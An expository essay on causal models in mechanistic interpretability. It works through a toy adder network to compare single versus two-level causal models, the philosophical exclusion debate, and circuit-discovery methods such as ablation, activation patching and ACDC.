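# Causal models for several levels of description in neural network interpretability

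## Levels of description in a neural network and the causal models used for them

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a trained neural network, not only which outputs it gives for which inputs. Researchers describe a network both as numbers and in terms of concepts and algorithms. The numbers are the weights, which training sets, and the activations, which each input produces. A description in terms of algorithms might be "it adds the first two numbers, then the third". Around 2020, a group working on image models built a research programme called "Circuits" around this second kind of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes the programme as treating networks as compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms.

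Researchers intend both descriptions causally. Earlier activations determine later ones, and the sum of the first two numbers determines the answer. But the sum consists of activations, roughly as a traffic jam consists of cars, and is not a separate effect of them. Ordinary causal graphs connect causes with separate effects and were not designed for this relation. The question is what kind of causal model can include both descriptions and represent the relation between them correctly.

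*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that all the low-level causal facts about a neural network are already available, since its weights, activation functions and vectors account for everything it does. But this account doesn't help people see any principle in how the network works. The paper looks for a more useful description at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the low-level details and the input-output behaviour. It compares this to studying the weather or an economy, where researchers group huge numbers of interacting "microvariables" into a few "macrovariables".

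### A trained network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables or from outside inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks according to the flame, if there is meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed, meat is on the grill and the knob is at 3, then the flame is 3 and the meat is well done. The knob and the igniter are exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The gas level, the flame and the state of the meat are endogenous variables, whose values the equations compute.

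An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the equation that normally determines it and leaving every other equation unchanged. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(X = x). Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low fire performs do(Flame = 1). The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3. The equations are causal rather than merely algebraic because an intervention can affect only the variables that depend on the one it sets.

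A feedforward neural network fits this definition directly. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses these steps as the structural equations, with z = Wa + b for the weighted sum plus bias and σ(z) for the activation, where a is the vector of the previous layer's activations. The activations are the variables, and the weights and biases are constants in the equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same scheme to networks in general. Hidden states, attention patterns and outputs are endogenous variables, inputs are exogenous variables, and the network's computation graph is the causal graph. The paper also describes this view as standard in the field.

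Such a model is deterministic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) illustrates this with a three-step network in which fixing the input and the intervention also fixes all the activations and the output. Probability enters only because the researcher draws inputs from some distribution, such as arithmetic prompts or photographs of dogs. Language models pick their next word partly at random, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model does sums, treats the logits (the raw scores for each possible next word) as the output, which leaves the random draw outside the causal model.

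Causal interventions also apply literally to a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an intervention as fixing the activations of chosen neurons to specified values during a run while the rest of the network operates as usual, which is almost exactly the definition of do(X = x). Zeroing a neuron is an intervention in this sense, and so is "patching", where the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A soft intervention replaces an equation with a different equation instead of a constant. In an example from *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the researcher replaces the computation of a group of units with a simple affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress that one can measure and set a network's microvariables with perfect precision. In medicine, setting even one variable takes more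 effort, and a randomised trial is often the best option available.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* states explicitly that the structural causal model defines what it means to intervene on a computation, but does not describe causes in the outside world. For example, a network that predicts rain from photographs of umbrellas has units that cause its output, even though umbrellas don't cause rain.

The graph alone is also not very useful. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues derive its arrows from the equations. Y is a parent of X if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, changing Y can change the value that the equation for X returns. In a typical trained network hardly any weight is exactly zero, so by this rule nearly every unit has an arrow to nearly every unit in the next layer. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) concludes that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link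 to all neurons downstream and thus reproduce the architecture, which the engineers already knew.

The choice of variables also affects which causes count as direct. X may be a direct cause of Y in one set of variables but not in a larger set that includes an intermediate variable. Causal models of neural networks routinely use different variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats a whole layer as one vector-valued variable, while *Causal Mechanism Reduction* treats each unit as its own variable, and both are correct models of the same kind of network.

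### A network small enough to compute by hand

The differences between classes of causal model are easier to see in a network small enough to list all its states in a table. The example network has three independent inputs, x, y and z, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability one half. Three hidden units copy the inputs, so h1 = x, h2 = y and h3 = z, and the output is their sum, o = h1 + h2 + h3. Each hidden unit has weight 1 from the input it copies and weight 0 from the other two, the output has weight 1 from each hidden unit, and all biases are zero.

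In the high-level description, the network first computes S = x + y and then o = S + z, although no unit holds S.

This network is based on a teaching example from the Stanford AI Lab, in which a network with three hidden neurons adds three numbers. The hypothesis in that example is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate and then combines them, with a single neuron representing the intermediate sum. The network here deliberately spreads that sum across two units, so that different unit values can give the same sum. For example, S = 1 when (h1, h2) is (0, 1) or (1, 0).

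A second output, d = h1 − h2, tells those two cases apart.

| h1 | h2 | S | d | o if z = 0 | o if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The two middle rows have the same S and, for every value of z, the same o, but they differ in d. S omits only which unit is on when exactly one of them is. That information doesn't affect o, but it is nearly all that d contains. S and d together determine both units, since h1 = (S + d)/2 and h2 = (S − d)/2.

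An ordinary intervention on this network is do(h1 = 1) on the input (0, 0, 0), which leaves x at 0 and gives o = 1 and d = 1. This result distinguishes a network in which o reads h1 from one in which o reads x directly and h1 is idle. No amount of recorded data from normal runs could do so, because h1 and x never differ in those runs.

No single unit corresponds to S, so a researcher performing do(S = 1) has to set (h1, h2) to either (0, 1) or (1, 0). Both choices give o = 1 + z, but the first gives d = −1 and the second gives d = 1. The intervention therefore has a definite effect on o but not on d, and a class of causal models has to handle this ambiguity.

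### Causal graphs with probabilities

Much of the theory of causation uses probabilities instead of exact equations. Its central object is the causal Bayes net, which is a directed acyclic graph of causal arrows together with a probability distribution that factorises along it. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. "Factorises" means that the probability of a complete state is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given the values of its parents. In the small network, the factors for x, y and z are each 1/2. Every other factor is 1 if the variable's value obeys its equation and 0 if it does not, so each of the eight possible runs has probability 1/8.

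D-separation is a test for which variables the graph implies carry no information about each other. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012) define it compactly in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*. A collider on a path is a variable where two arrowheads meet. A path is open given a set of variables C if every collider on it is in C or has a descendant in C, and no other variable on it is in C. Two variables are d-separated given C if no path between them is open. In the small network, h1 and h2 are d-separated when C is empty, because every path between them runs through o or d, and both are colliders. They are not d-separated given o. If o = 1, exactly one hidden unit is on, so anyone who learns that h1 is on also knows that h2 is off.

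The Markov condition requires every independence that the graph implies to hold in the probability distribution. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. For example, someone who knows h1, h2 and h3 learns nothing more about o from x, y and z. The condition presupposes that the model omits no common cause. A model with only o and d as variables violates it, since o = 0 implies d = 0 although neither causes the other. Neighbouring pixels, or the words of a sentence, are dependent, so a graph that has them as separate variables with no arrows between them also violates the condition. Treating the whole input as a single variable, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* does, avoids this problem.

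Faithfulness is the converse condition that the graph must imply every independence in the distribution, so that no two variables are independent by coincidence. *Graphical Causal Models*, a set of notes on the subject, likens a violation to an elaborate conspiracy among the probabilities, which almost any small change to them would break up. Mani and colleagues state this precisely for linear or discrete models, where the parameter values at which faithfulness fails form a set of measure zero. This should not reassure anyone who works on neural networks, because exact equations fall inside that set. In the small network, h1 has an arrow to o, so the graph does not imply that they are independent given x. They are independent anyway, because h1 cannot vary once x is known and so carries no further information about o. If h1 copied x with an error rate of one per cent, the dependence would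 return.

The exactness of the equations matters little for the units themselves, because the researcher already has the equations and needs no statistics to find the arrows. It does matter for methods that try to infer causal structure from data. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the standard work by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, counts the Markov condition and faithfulness among the axioms for such methods. A high-level variable such as S adds more exact equations, because it is an exact function of lower-level variables.

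### Levels, layers and realisation

A level is a set of variables that describes the whole system at one degree of detail. The inputs, the three hidden units and the outputs form one level of the small network. The variables x, y, z, S and o form a coarser level.

Layers are successive steps of one computation, while levels are different descriptions of the same step. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often say that the early layers of an image network detect "low-level" features such as edges and the later ones "high-level" features such as faces. An edge detector in an early layer causes activity in a later layer, and a researcher can set either of them separately. This gives a practical test. A researcher can hold x at 0 and set h1 to 1, so x and h1 belong to different layers. S, however, is the sum of h1 and h2, so when h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, S is already 1, with no further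 processing or lapse of time. No one can hold h1 and h2 at 0 and set S to 2, in this network or in any modification of it that keeps S as their sum.

The two kinds of structure need not even match in number. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a network of thirteen variables for a task from animal psychology, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (same or different). The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Their high-level model is a logical circuit with three steps: four inputs, then one variable for each pair that records whether its members match, then a comparison of those two variables. Each of the two variables corresponds to two units in the first hidden layer and has the value "same" when those units are equal. The second hidden layer has no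 counterpart in the circuit, even though the circuit describes the network as a whole. For inputs of 0 and 1, the example also has the feature of the small network, since a mismatched pair puts the two units at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both count as "different".

The low-level state h1 = 1, h2 = 0 realises the high-level state S = 1, meaning that it both fixes and constitutes that state. The term "realisation" comes from the philosophy of mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* calls its correct characterisation a contentious matter. Philosophers do agree that one high-level state can have many different realisers. Hilary Putnam used this observation in 1967 to argue against the view that each kind of mental state is identical with a kind of brain state. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, and it is hard to believe that their very different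 nervous systems share a single physical-chemical state whenever they do.

Defenders of the identity view had a good answer. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a solid or a plasma, yet physicists still regard the reduction of temperature to the motion of molecules as a success. David Lewis argued that such identities hold only within a domain, so pain could be one thing in humans and another in molluscs. This answer works less well when the same system has different realisers at different times. Later writers pressed this more radical form of the thesis, and it applies to neural networks. In a single network with fixed weights, S = 1 can have one realiser on one input and another on the next, so restricting the identity to "this network" still leaves both.

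Two low-level states can differ without being different realisers. *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* sets a stricter test. The two states must belong to the same kind in one taxonomy and to different kinds in another, the factors that separate them in the second must be among those that unite them in the first, and the difference must not just be variation that the first taxonomy already allows within the kind. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) of h1 and h2 pass because the two values that distinguish them are also the values that add up to 1. Two runs that differ only in h3 fail, even if both have S = 1, because h3 does not contribute to S.

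Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that if a high-level state has many realisers (multiple realisability), the only thing at the low level that always accompanies it is a disjunction, "this state or that state or that one". He thought such a disjunction was very unlikely to figure in any law of the lower-level science. In the small network, the disjunction "(0, 1) or (1, 0)" does figure in a law about o, which is that o then equals 1 + z, but there is no such law about d. Whether the realisers of S = 1 form one causal kind therefore depends on the output being considered. This is harder to check in real networks, because activations are real numbers and the realisers of a high-level value fill regions of a space with thousands of dimensions.

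### One model or two

According to the encyclopedia's entry on causal models, they rest on a difference-making notion of cause, in which, roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y. By that standard, S is a cause of o, because raising S from 1 to 2 raises o by one. The units h1 and h2 are also causes of o. But no causal arrow runs between S and the units in either direction, so anyone giving a theory of this situation has to choose where to put S.

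A theory can put x, y, z, the hidden units, S, o and d in a single model. One probability distribution then covers both levels, so questions that mix them have a straightforward meaning. For example, the probability that h1 is on given S = 1 is one half. But some lines in the graph no longer stand for causation, so the theory needs a new rule for what they mean, and another for what happens to h1 and h2 when someone intervenes on S.

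A theory can instead use two structural causal models, one for the network and one for the algorithm, each with its own variables, equations and interventions. The theory then defines, from outside both models, when the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* takes this approach and writes both the network and the hypotheses about it as causal models. All the standard definitions apply unchanged within each model. The difficulty is relating the two models, which requires at least an alignment map, a function that assigns a value of S to each state of h1 and h2. A high-level model that contains S and o but not d can be exactly right about everything it includes. If d is added while S remains the model's only information about h1 and h2, no equation for d will be correct.

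## What goes wrong when one causal Bayes net holds both levels

A single causal Bayes net containing both levels would remove the need to relate two models. Three variables are enough to test this idea on the small network: the pair of units H = (h1, h2), their sum S and the output o. The third input z need not be a variable in the net, and it accounts for any uncertainty about o that remains given S.

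### Independences that no graph can match

Given S, the pair H carries no further information about o. Since o = S + z, someone who knows that S = 1 expects o to be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and learning which of the two units is on doesn't change that. Given H, S carries no further information about o either, because S is the sum of the two units. But o is not independent of H and S taken together, because o = 3 in half of the runs with S = 2 and in none of the runs with S = 0.

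Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, describe the same pattern for any list of numbers, its mean, and a third variable that equals the mean plus independent noise. They point out that these three facts contradict the intersection axiom, a rule that d-separation obeys in every graph:

*If A is d-separated from B given C, and A is d-separated from C given B, then A is d-separated from B and C together.*

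To see why, let A be o, and suppose that some path from o to S or H is open when nothing is given. Such a path has no colliders. If it reaches S first, the part from o to S doesn't pass through H and has no colliders, so conditioning on H cannot close it, and o and S are not d-separated given H. If it reaches H first, the same reasoning shows that o and H are not d-separated given S. So if both conditional separations hold, no path from o to S or H is open when nothing is given. This is true whatever else the graph contains, so adding x, y, z or h3 as further nodes doesn't help.

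A faithful graph must imply both conditional independences. By the axiom, it would then also d-separate o from H and S together, and the Markov condition would make o independent of them. But o depends on them, so a graph over these variables can be Markov or faithful, but not both. D-separation always satisfies the axiom. Probabilities can violate it here because some combinations of values, such as H = (0, 0) with S = 2, have probability zero. If every combination had positive probability, the axiom would hold for probabilities too.

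The usual defence of faithfulness, that violations are fragile coincidences, fails for the independence of S and o given H. S is the sum of the units by definition, so H determines S whatever the weights are. A change to the weights can remove the other independence, between H and o given S. If the weight from h1 to o were 1.1 instead of 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce different outputs, so H would carry information about o even given S. The graph S ← H → o would then be both Markov and faithful, but S would be a slightly wrong summary of what the output depends on. The clash appears exactly when the high-level description is right, meaning that S captures everything about the two units that matters to o.

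A common kind of algorithm for inferring causes from data starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line between any two that are independent given other variables. Here it deletes the line between H and o, because they are independent given S, and the line between S and o, because they are independent given H. The resulting graph wrongly shows that nothing at either level affects the output.

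An older criterion, D-separation with a capital D, extends d-separation to nodes that are deterministic functions of their parents. Knowing all of such a node's parents counts as knowing the node, so conditioning on H also closes paths that lead out through S. Garrabrant and colleagues state without proof that D-separation does not cover the present case. The likely reason is that it closes paths only at intermediate nodes, and S is an endpoint of the path S → o. Extending the rule to endpoints would recover this independence but still miss others. In the small network, h2 = S − h1, so h2 is independent of y given S and h1. D-separation still treats h2 and y as connected by the arrow y → h2, because it counts a node as known when its parents are known, but not when the node can be calculated from a child and the child's other parents. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graphical test with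 a criterion they call structural independence.

### Setting S to 2

Researchers can set the activations of a neural network directly, so they might accept a graph that misses an independence if it gave the right answers about interventions. The intervention do(S = 2) is a good test because S = 2 has only one realiser, (1, 1), so a wrong answer can't be due to the ambiguity that affects do(S = 1).

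In the network itself, a researcher who wants S = 2 switches on both units. Two Markov graphs are natural candidates for predicting the result. In the chain H → S → o, the units cause the sum and the sum causes the output. In the fork S ← H → o, the units cause both. Performing do(S = 2) in either graph means deleting the arrow from H to S and writing in the value 2. On the input (0, 0, 0), where o is normally 0, this gives:

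| | H | S | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with both units switched on | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Chain H → S → o after do(S = 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Fork S ← H → o after do(S = 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The chain gets o right but can leave H in a state that contradicts S. Over all inputs, H keeps its old distribution after the intervention, so it equals (1, 1) in only a quarter of the model's runs. The other three quarters combine values of H and S that cannot occur together in the network. Anything else that depends on H can also be wrong. If we add an arrow from H to d, the model gives d = 1 or d = −1 half of the time, although d is always 0 in the network when S = 2.

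The fork contains the same contradiction and also gets o wrong. In the fork, S behaves like a gauge needle, which moves with the pressure but doesn't change the pressure when someone pushes it.

Drawing arrows into o from both S and H doesn't determine how intervening on S affects o. The equation o = aS + (1 − a)(h1 + h2) + z fits every run of the network for any value of a, because S always equals h1 + h2. On the input (0, 0, 0), do(S = 2) then gives o = 2a, which could be any number. No experiment can measure a, because none can make S differ from h1 + h2.

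Reversing the arrow, to get S → H → o, gives the right answer for do(S = 2), because the units now depend on the sum. But do(H = (1, 1)) on the same input leaves S at 0, so the two levels now contradict each other under this intervention instead. To deal with this, causal models with constraints add an operation that disconnects variables from their usual equations, while some work on nested Bayesian networks still treats constitution as a causal arrow.

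### The exclusion argument

Philosophers of mind have debated a version of this problem, called causal exclusion, for decades. Jaegwon Kim considered a mental state that supervenes on a physical state, meaning that the mental state cannot change unless the physical state does. If the physical state is enough to cause some behaviour, the mental state seems to contribute nothing to causing it. Kim's argument assumes that one effect should not routinely have two complete causes. Michael Baumgartner published a version in 2009 and 2010 that does not need this assumption. Vera Hoffmann-Kolss and Brad Weslake each reconstruct it in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024).

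Baumgartner criticizes the interventionist theory of causation, which James Woodward set out in 2003. In this theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while every variable that is not on a causal path from X to Y stays fixed. Holding those variables fixed excludes confounders. Hoffmann-Kolss gives the example of someone who always swallows pills with a large glass of water. Water relieves headaches, so unless the experimenter fixes the amount of water, a useless pill will seem to work.

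Now let S be the supposed cause and o the effect. H is not on a causal path from S to o, so the experimenter has to hold H fixed. But S cannot change while H stays the same, so no intervention passes the test, and S is not a cause of o.

S still has no effects if we leave H out and the model contains only S and o. Woodward's original definition also requires an intervention on S to be uncorrelated with any cause of o that acts by a route not including S, whether or not that cause appears in the model. Switching on both units changes H, which affects o, so it doesn't count as an intervention on S. The same argument applies to every variable that is a function of others, not only to mental ones, and so to every high-level variable in interpretability.

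On the small network, the test excludes the low-level variable H as well as the high-level variable S. In a model that also contains S, H is a direct cause of o only if some change in H alters o while S stays fixed. The only change in H that keeps S fixed is the swap between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which does not affect o. So neither S nor H passes, and the model contains no cause of o, even though o plainly depends on the units. The discovery algorithm gave the same absurd result because it also requires each variable to have an effect beyond that of the other. This is a good reason to think that the fault lies in the test and not in high-level causes.

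### Exempting the realisers

Woodward replied in 2015 that experimenters should not have to hold realisers fixed. An intervention on S should set H in whatever way fits the new value of S, and the requirement to exclude confounders should cover only variables causally connected to S and o, not those connected to S by supervenience or definition. Under this rule, switching on both units is a valid way to perform do(S = 2). The output rises from 0 to 2, so S is a cause of o.

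There are good reasons for this view. Nobody studying whether a plant grows better with more than 70 millimetres of summer rain would try to vary whether the rain exceeds that threshold while holding the exact amount fixed. Weslake adds that for any variable, one can define others that depend on it logically. If experimenters had to hold all of those fixed, no variable would count as a cause.

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) still reject the exemption. They object to relaxing the conditions on interventions merely to make room for high-level causes. Their example is the EEG, a coarse summary of the brain's electrical activity, which cannot change unless the activity of neurons changes. They conclude that interventionist methods can't analyse the relation between the EEG and that activity. However, their subject is causation from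 a high-level state down to its own realiser, and they require a cause to come before its effect. An arrow from S to H fails that requirement, but an arrow from S to o meets it because the units have their values before the network computes the output. The objection therefore has much less force against an arrow from S to o.

A more serious problem, raised by Hoffmann-Kolss, is that it is hard to define which variables are exempt. Suppose the exemption covers every member of any set of variables that fixes the value of X. X fixes itself, so the set {X, Z} also fixes X, even when Z is irrelevant, and every variable becomes exempt. The natural repair is to exempt only variables that the set needs in order to fix X. But if X and Y are unrelated numbers, the set {X + Y, Y} fixes X and needs Y to do so, because X + Y alone does not fix X. Y is therefore exempt when the experimenter tests X. The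 same construction works for almost any pair of variables. In the headache example, a variable that records whether the person takes both the pill and the water or neither replaces the sum, and the water no longer counts as a confounder.

In the small network, X + Y is S, the variable the researcher cares about, so it isn't an artificial variable that no scientist would use. S and h2 together fix h1, since h1 = S − h2, but S alone does not. So an experimenter who tests the effect of h1 is free to let h2 change along with it. If the network had another output that copied h2, switching on both units would change that output, and the experimenter would credit h1 with an effect it doesn't have.

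A ban on sums of variables already in the model would remove S itself, and Hoffmann-Kolss shows that more elaborate constructions can evade such bans. She thinks no purely formal rule will work and that a solution needs a substantial metaphysical notion. One candidate is grounding, a relation that holds when one fact is true because of another. S has its value because of h1 and h2, but h1 does not have its value because of S and h2.

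Grounding is controversial in metaphysics, but a researcher studying a neural network can instead declare that only activations count as realisers, since the program computes h1 and h2 and never computes S. This blocks the trick with {S, h2}. The declaration has to come from outside the Bayes net. It can't be derived from the probabilities, because S and d determine h1 and h2 just as completely as h1 and h2 determine S and d.

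### Keeping the levels in separate models

Weslake instead forbids mixed models, which contain both a high-level variable and its realisers. He requires the variables in a model to be independently manipulable, meaning that every proper subset of them can be set to every combination of values. H = (0, 0) with S = 2 is impossible, so no legitimate model that also includes o contains both H and S.

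The ban alone doesn't answer Baumgartner's objection, because Woodward's original definition of an intervention also covers causes outside the model. Weslake therefore narrows the definition so that an intervention on S has to be independent only of those other causes of o that could appear in a model together with S and o. H isn't a confounder under this definition because it couldn't appear in such a model, but the input z could, so the experimenter still must not change z when intervening on S. S is then a cause of o in a model with S, z and o, H is a cause of o in a model with H, z and o, and the two results are compatible.

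Weslake justifies this by arguing that a variable can be a confounder only if someone could, at least in principle, vary it separately. He finds the same idea in the philosopher Elliott Sober's work on probabilistic causation, where a cause has to make a difference only in background conditions for which the relevant probabilities exist. In the small network, the probability of o = 2 given S = 2 and H = (0, 0) doesn't exist, because that combination of S and H has probability zero.

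Hoffmann-Kolss considers this technically better than an exemption, but she points to a drawback. The requirement has to distinguish how H fixes S from how ordinary causes fix their effects. A pendulum's length fixes its period by a law of physics. If that kind of necessity counted, the two could never appear in one model, and length could not be a cause of period. So Weslake needs metaphysical necessity to be stronger than necessity by the laws of nature, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. The distinction is unusually easy to draw in neural networks, because a researcher can override the link from x to h1 but not the one from H to S.

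Separate models have another drawback. Hoffmann-Kolss notes that large causal models in the life and social sciences often mix levels, and she takes this as a reason to look for rules that permit it. Interpretability researchers also need to mix levels, because asking whether a certain unit helps to realise S involves variables from both. Research on causal abstraction nevertheless keeps the levels in different models and relates them by a map. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers separate the levels because they cannot put such variables together in one causal graph.

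Weslake also describes a weakness that his solution exposes in the interventionist theory. His example, from Michael Rescorla's work, is a pocket calculator whose internal states have meanings that depend partly on their physical properties and partly on how people interpret them. If the interpretation stays fixed, changing the meaning requires a physical change, which can alter the output. But people can also change the meaning by reinterpreting the same physical state, and then the output stays the same. The interventionist theory counts the meaning as a cause of the output because it requires only that X affect Y in one legitimate model. Weslake thinks the meaning is not a cause. Yet he can't exclude every case with this structure, because air is a cause of a match lighting even though its presence depends on both oxygen and other gases, and only the oxygen matters for lighting the match.

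The labels that researchers give to activations raise the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher defines a variable V that equals S under one codebook and 2 − S under another. Under a fixed codebook, changing V requires changing the units, which can change o. Switching codebooks also changes V, but it does not change the network. V still qualifies as a cause of o under either codebook, so a successful intervention on a labelled variable is evidence that the activations matter, but much weaker evidence that the label is correct.

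### Updating beliefs without interventions

Despite these problems, the chain and the fork both satisfy the Markov condition. The distribution factorises along either graph, with every probability of S given H equal to zero or one. Each graph fails to show one independence, so it is less informative, but its probabilities are still correct.

Suppose we observe o = 1. Three equally likely runs produce this output, each with exactly one of h1, h2 and h3 on. So S = 1 has probability two thirds, and h1 is on with probability one third. The chain, the fork and S → H → o all give these numbers. Conditioning on an observation uses only the joint probability distribution, so every graph along which that distribution factorises gives the same answers, whatever its arrows stand for. An intervention replaces one of the factors with a constant, so its result depends on which factors the graph has. This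 is why the three graphs give different results for do(S = 2).

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayes net over several levels in this way to assess whether an AI system has the capacity for consciousness. Theories of consciousness disagree about which level of description matters. The paper arranges five levels from coarse to fine: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the self-maintenance of an organism, and the interaction of an organism with its environment. For each level i, a yes-or-no variable Ci records whether the system has the organisation that is sufficient for consciousness according to theories at that level. These variables form a chain, C5 → C4 → C3 → C2 → C1, from the finest level to the coarsest. Each variable also has arrows to observable indicators, such as signs of metacognitive monitoring at the level of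 computation. Evidence about one level can then change the probabilities at the others.

In a strict version of the model, a yes at one level guarantees a yes at the next coarser level. Given the same evidence and parameters, someone who thinks behaviour is what matters for consciousness must therefore be at least as confident that the system is conscious as someone who thinks computation is what matters. Chandaria and colleagues give a counterexample to the guarantee, a patient with complete locked-in syndrome who is awake and thinking but has no behaviour at all. They go on to use a version with probabilistic links.

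Even the strict links are weaker than the link between H and S. C2 being true guarantees that C1 is true, but C1 can be either true or false when C2 is false, so C1 is not a function of C2. Chandaria and colleagues explain that this guarantee is a further assumption that doesn't follow from supervenience. A complete description at a fine level determines the complete description at a coarser one, but an organisation that satisfies the theories at one level need not satisfy the theories at the next. These weaker links also avoid the conflict with the intersection axiom, because C2 still carries information about C1 when C3 is false, whereas S carries no information about o once H is known.

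The arrows in this network represent dependence between descriptions, not causation. This does no harm when the network is used to turn observed indicators into probabilities, since nobody using it sets C4 to true to see what happens to C2. It would mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether adding self-maintenance to a language model would also give it the right kind of computation. The probability of C2 given C4 describes how often the two occur together, and building one into a new system could have a quite different result. Interpretability researchers face the same kind of question whenever they patch an activation, so they need a model that gets both interventions and probabilities right.

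## Circuits as a causal graph of network components

In the simplest causal model in use for neural networks, all the variables are parts of the network. This avoids the conflict between H and S by leaving S out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E) of nodes and weighted connections, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) responsible for a given task. Researchers find the subgraph by intervening on the network, then label each node with a concept that describes what it does.

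*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. The model's task is to complete a sentence that introduces two people, for example Mary and John, and breaks off just as John is giving something to someone. The correct completion is "Mary". The circuit contains 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and the "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output.

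### Finding the subgraph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. First, the researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the metric is the total probability of numbers above 17 minus that of the other numbers. Next, the researcher chooses how detailed the graph will be. Its nodes can be attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main component of each layer, which processes each position separately) or single neurons. Finally, the researcher intervenes on nodes or edges and removes those that have little effect on the metric.

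One such intervention is ablation, which removes a node's contribution. Zero ablation sets the node's output to 0. But later components may rely on the node's average output as a constant, so setting it to 0 can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the node's output with its mean over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammatical information.

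Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation copied in, and measure how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the experiment finds only components that handle the difference between the landmarks. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find the components that represent the language.

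Conmy and colleagues automated the last of their three steps with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the behaviour, and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. If the change is below a threshold, it deletes the edge. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the result depends on the settings. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did badly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead.

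### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean in these tests

Patching can go in two directions. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, Heimersheim and Nanda call those activations necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the activations are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If a component needs both of its inputs (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

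On the small network, let the clean input be (1, 1, 0), which gives o = 2, and the corrupted input (0, 0, 0), which gives o = 0. Patching then gives these values of o:

| Patched units | Noising the clean run | Denoising the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 2 |
| h3 | 2 | 0 |

Unit h3 has no effect here because it is 0 on both inputs. A circuit based on this pair of inputs would omit it, even though it feeds into o as strongly as the others. Patching results apply only to the prompts used and the differences between them.

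Each of the other two units accounts for half the change in o. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) calls such an arrangement an ADDER gate. With a yes-or-no metric, the same units appear to form a different gate. If the metric is whether o equals 2, they form an AND gate, so h1 is necessary but not sufficient. If the metric is whether o is above 0, they form an OR gate, so h1 is sufficient but not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploratory work, partly because a threshold can hide a real contributor or make one of many contributors look decisive.

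A set of activations can also be sufficient without including the whole circuit. Patching o alone fully restores the clean output, because o already reflects the clean values of everything before it. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of nodes that together carry all the relevant information at some stage.

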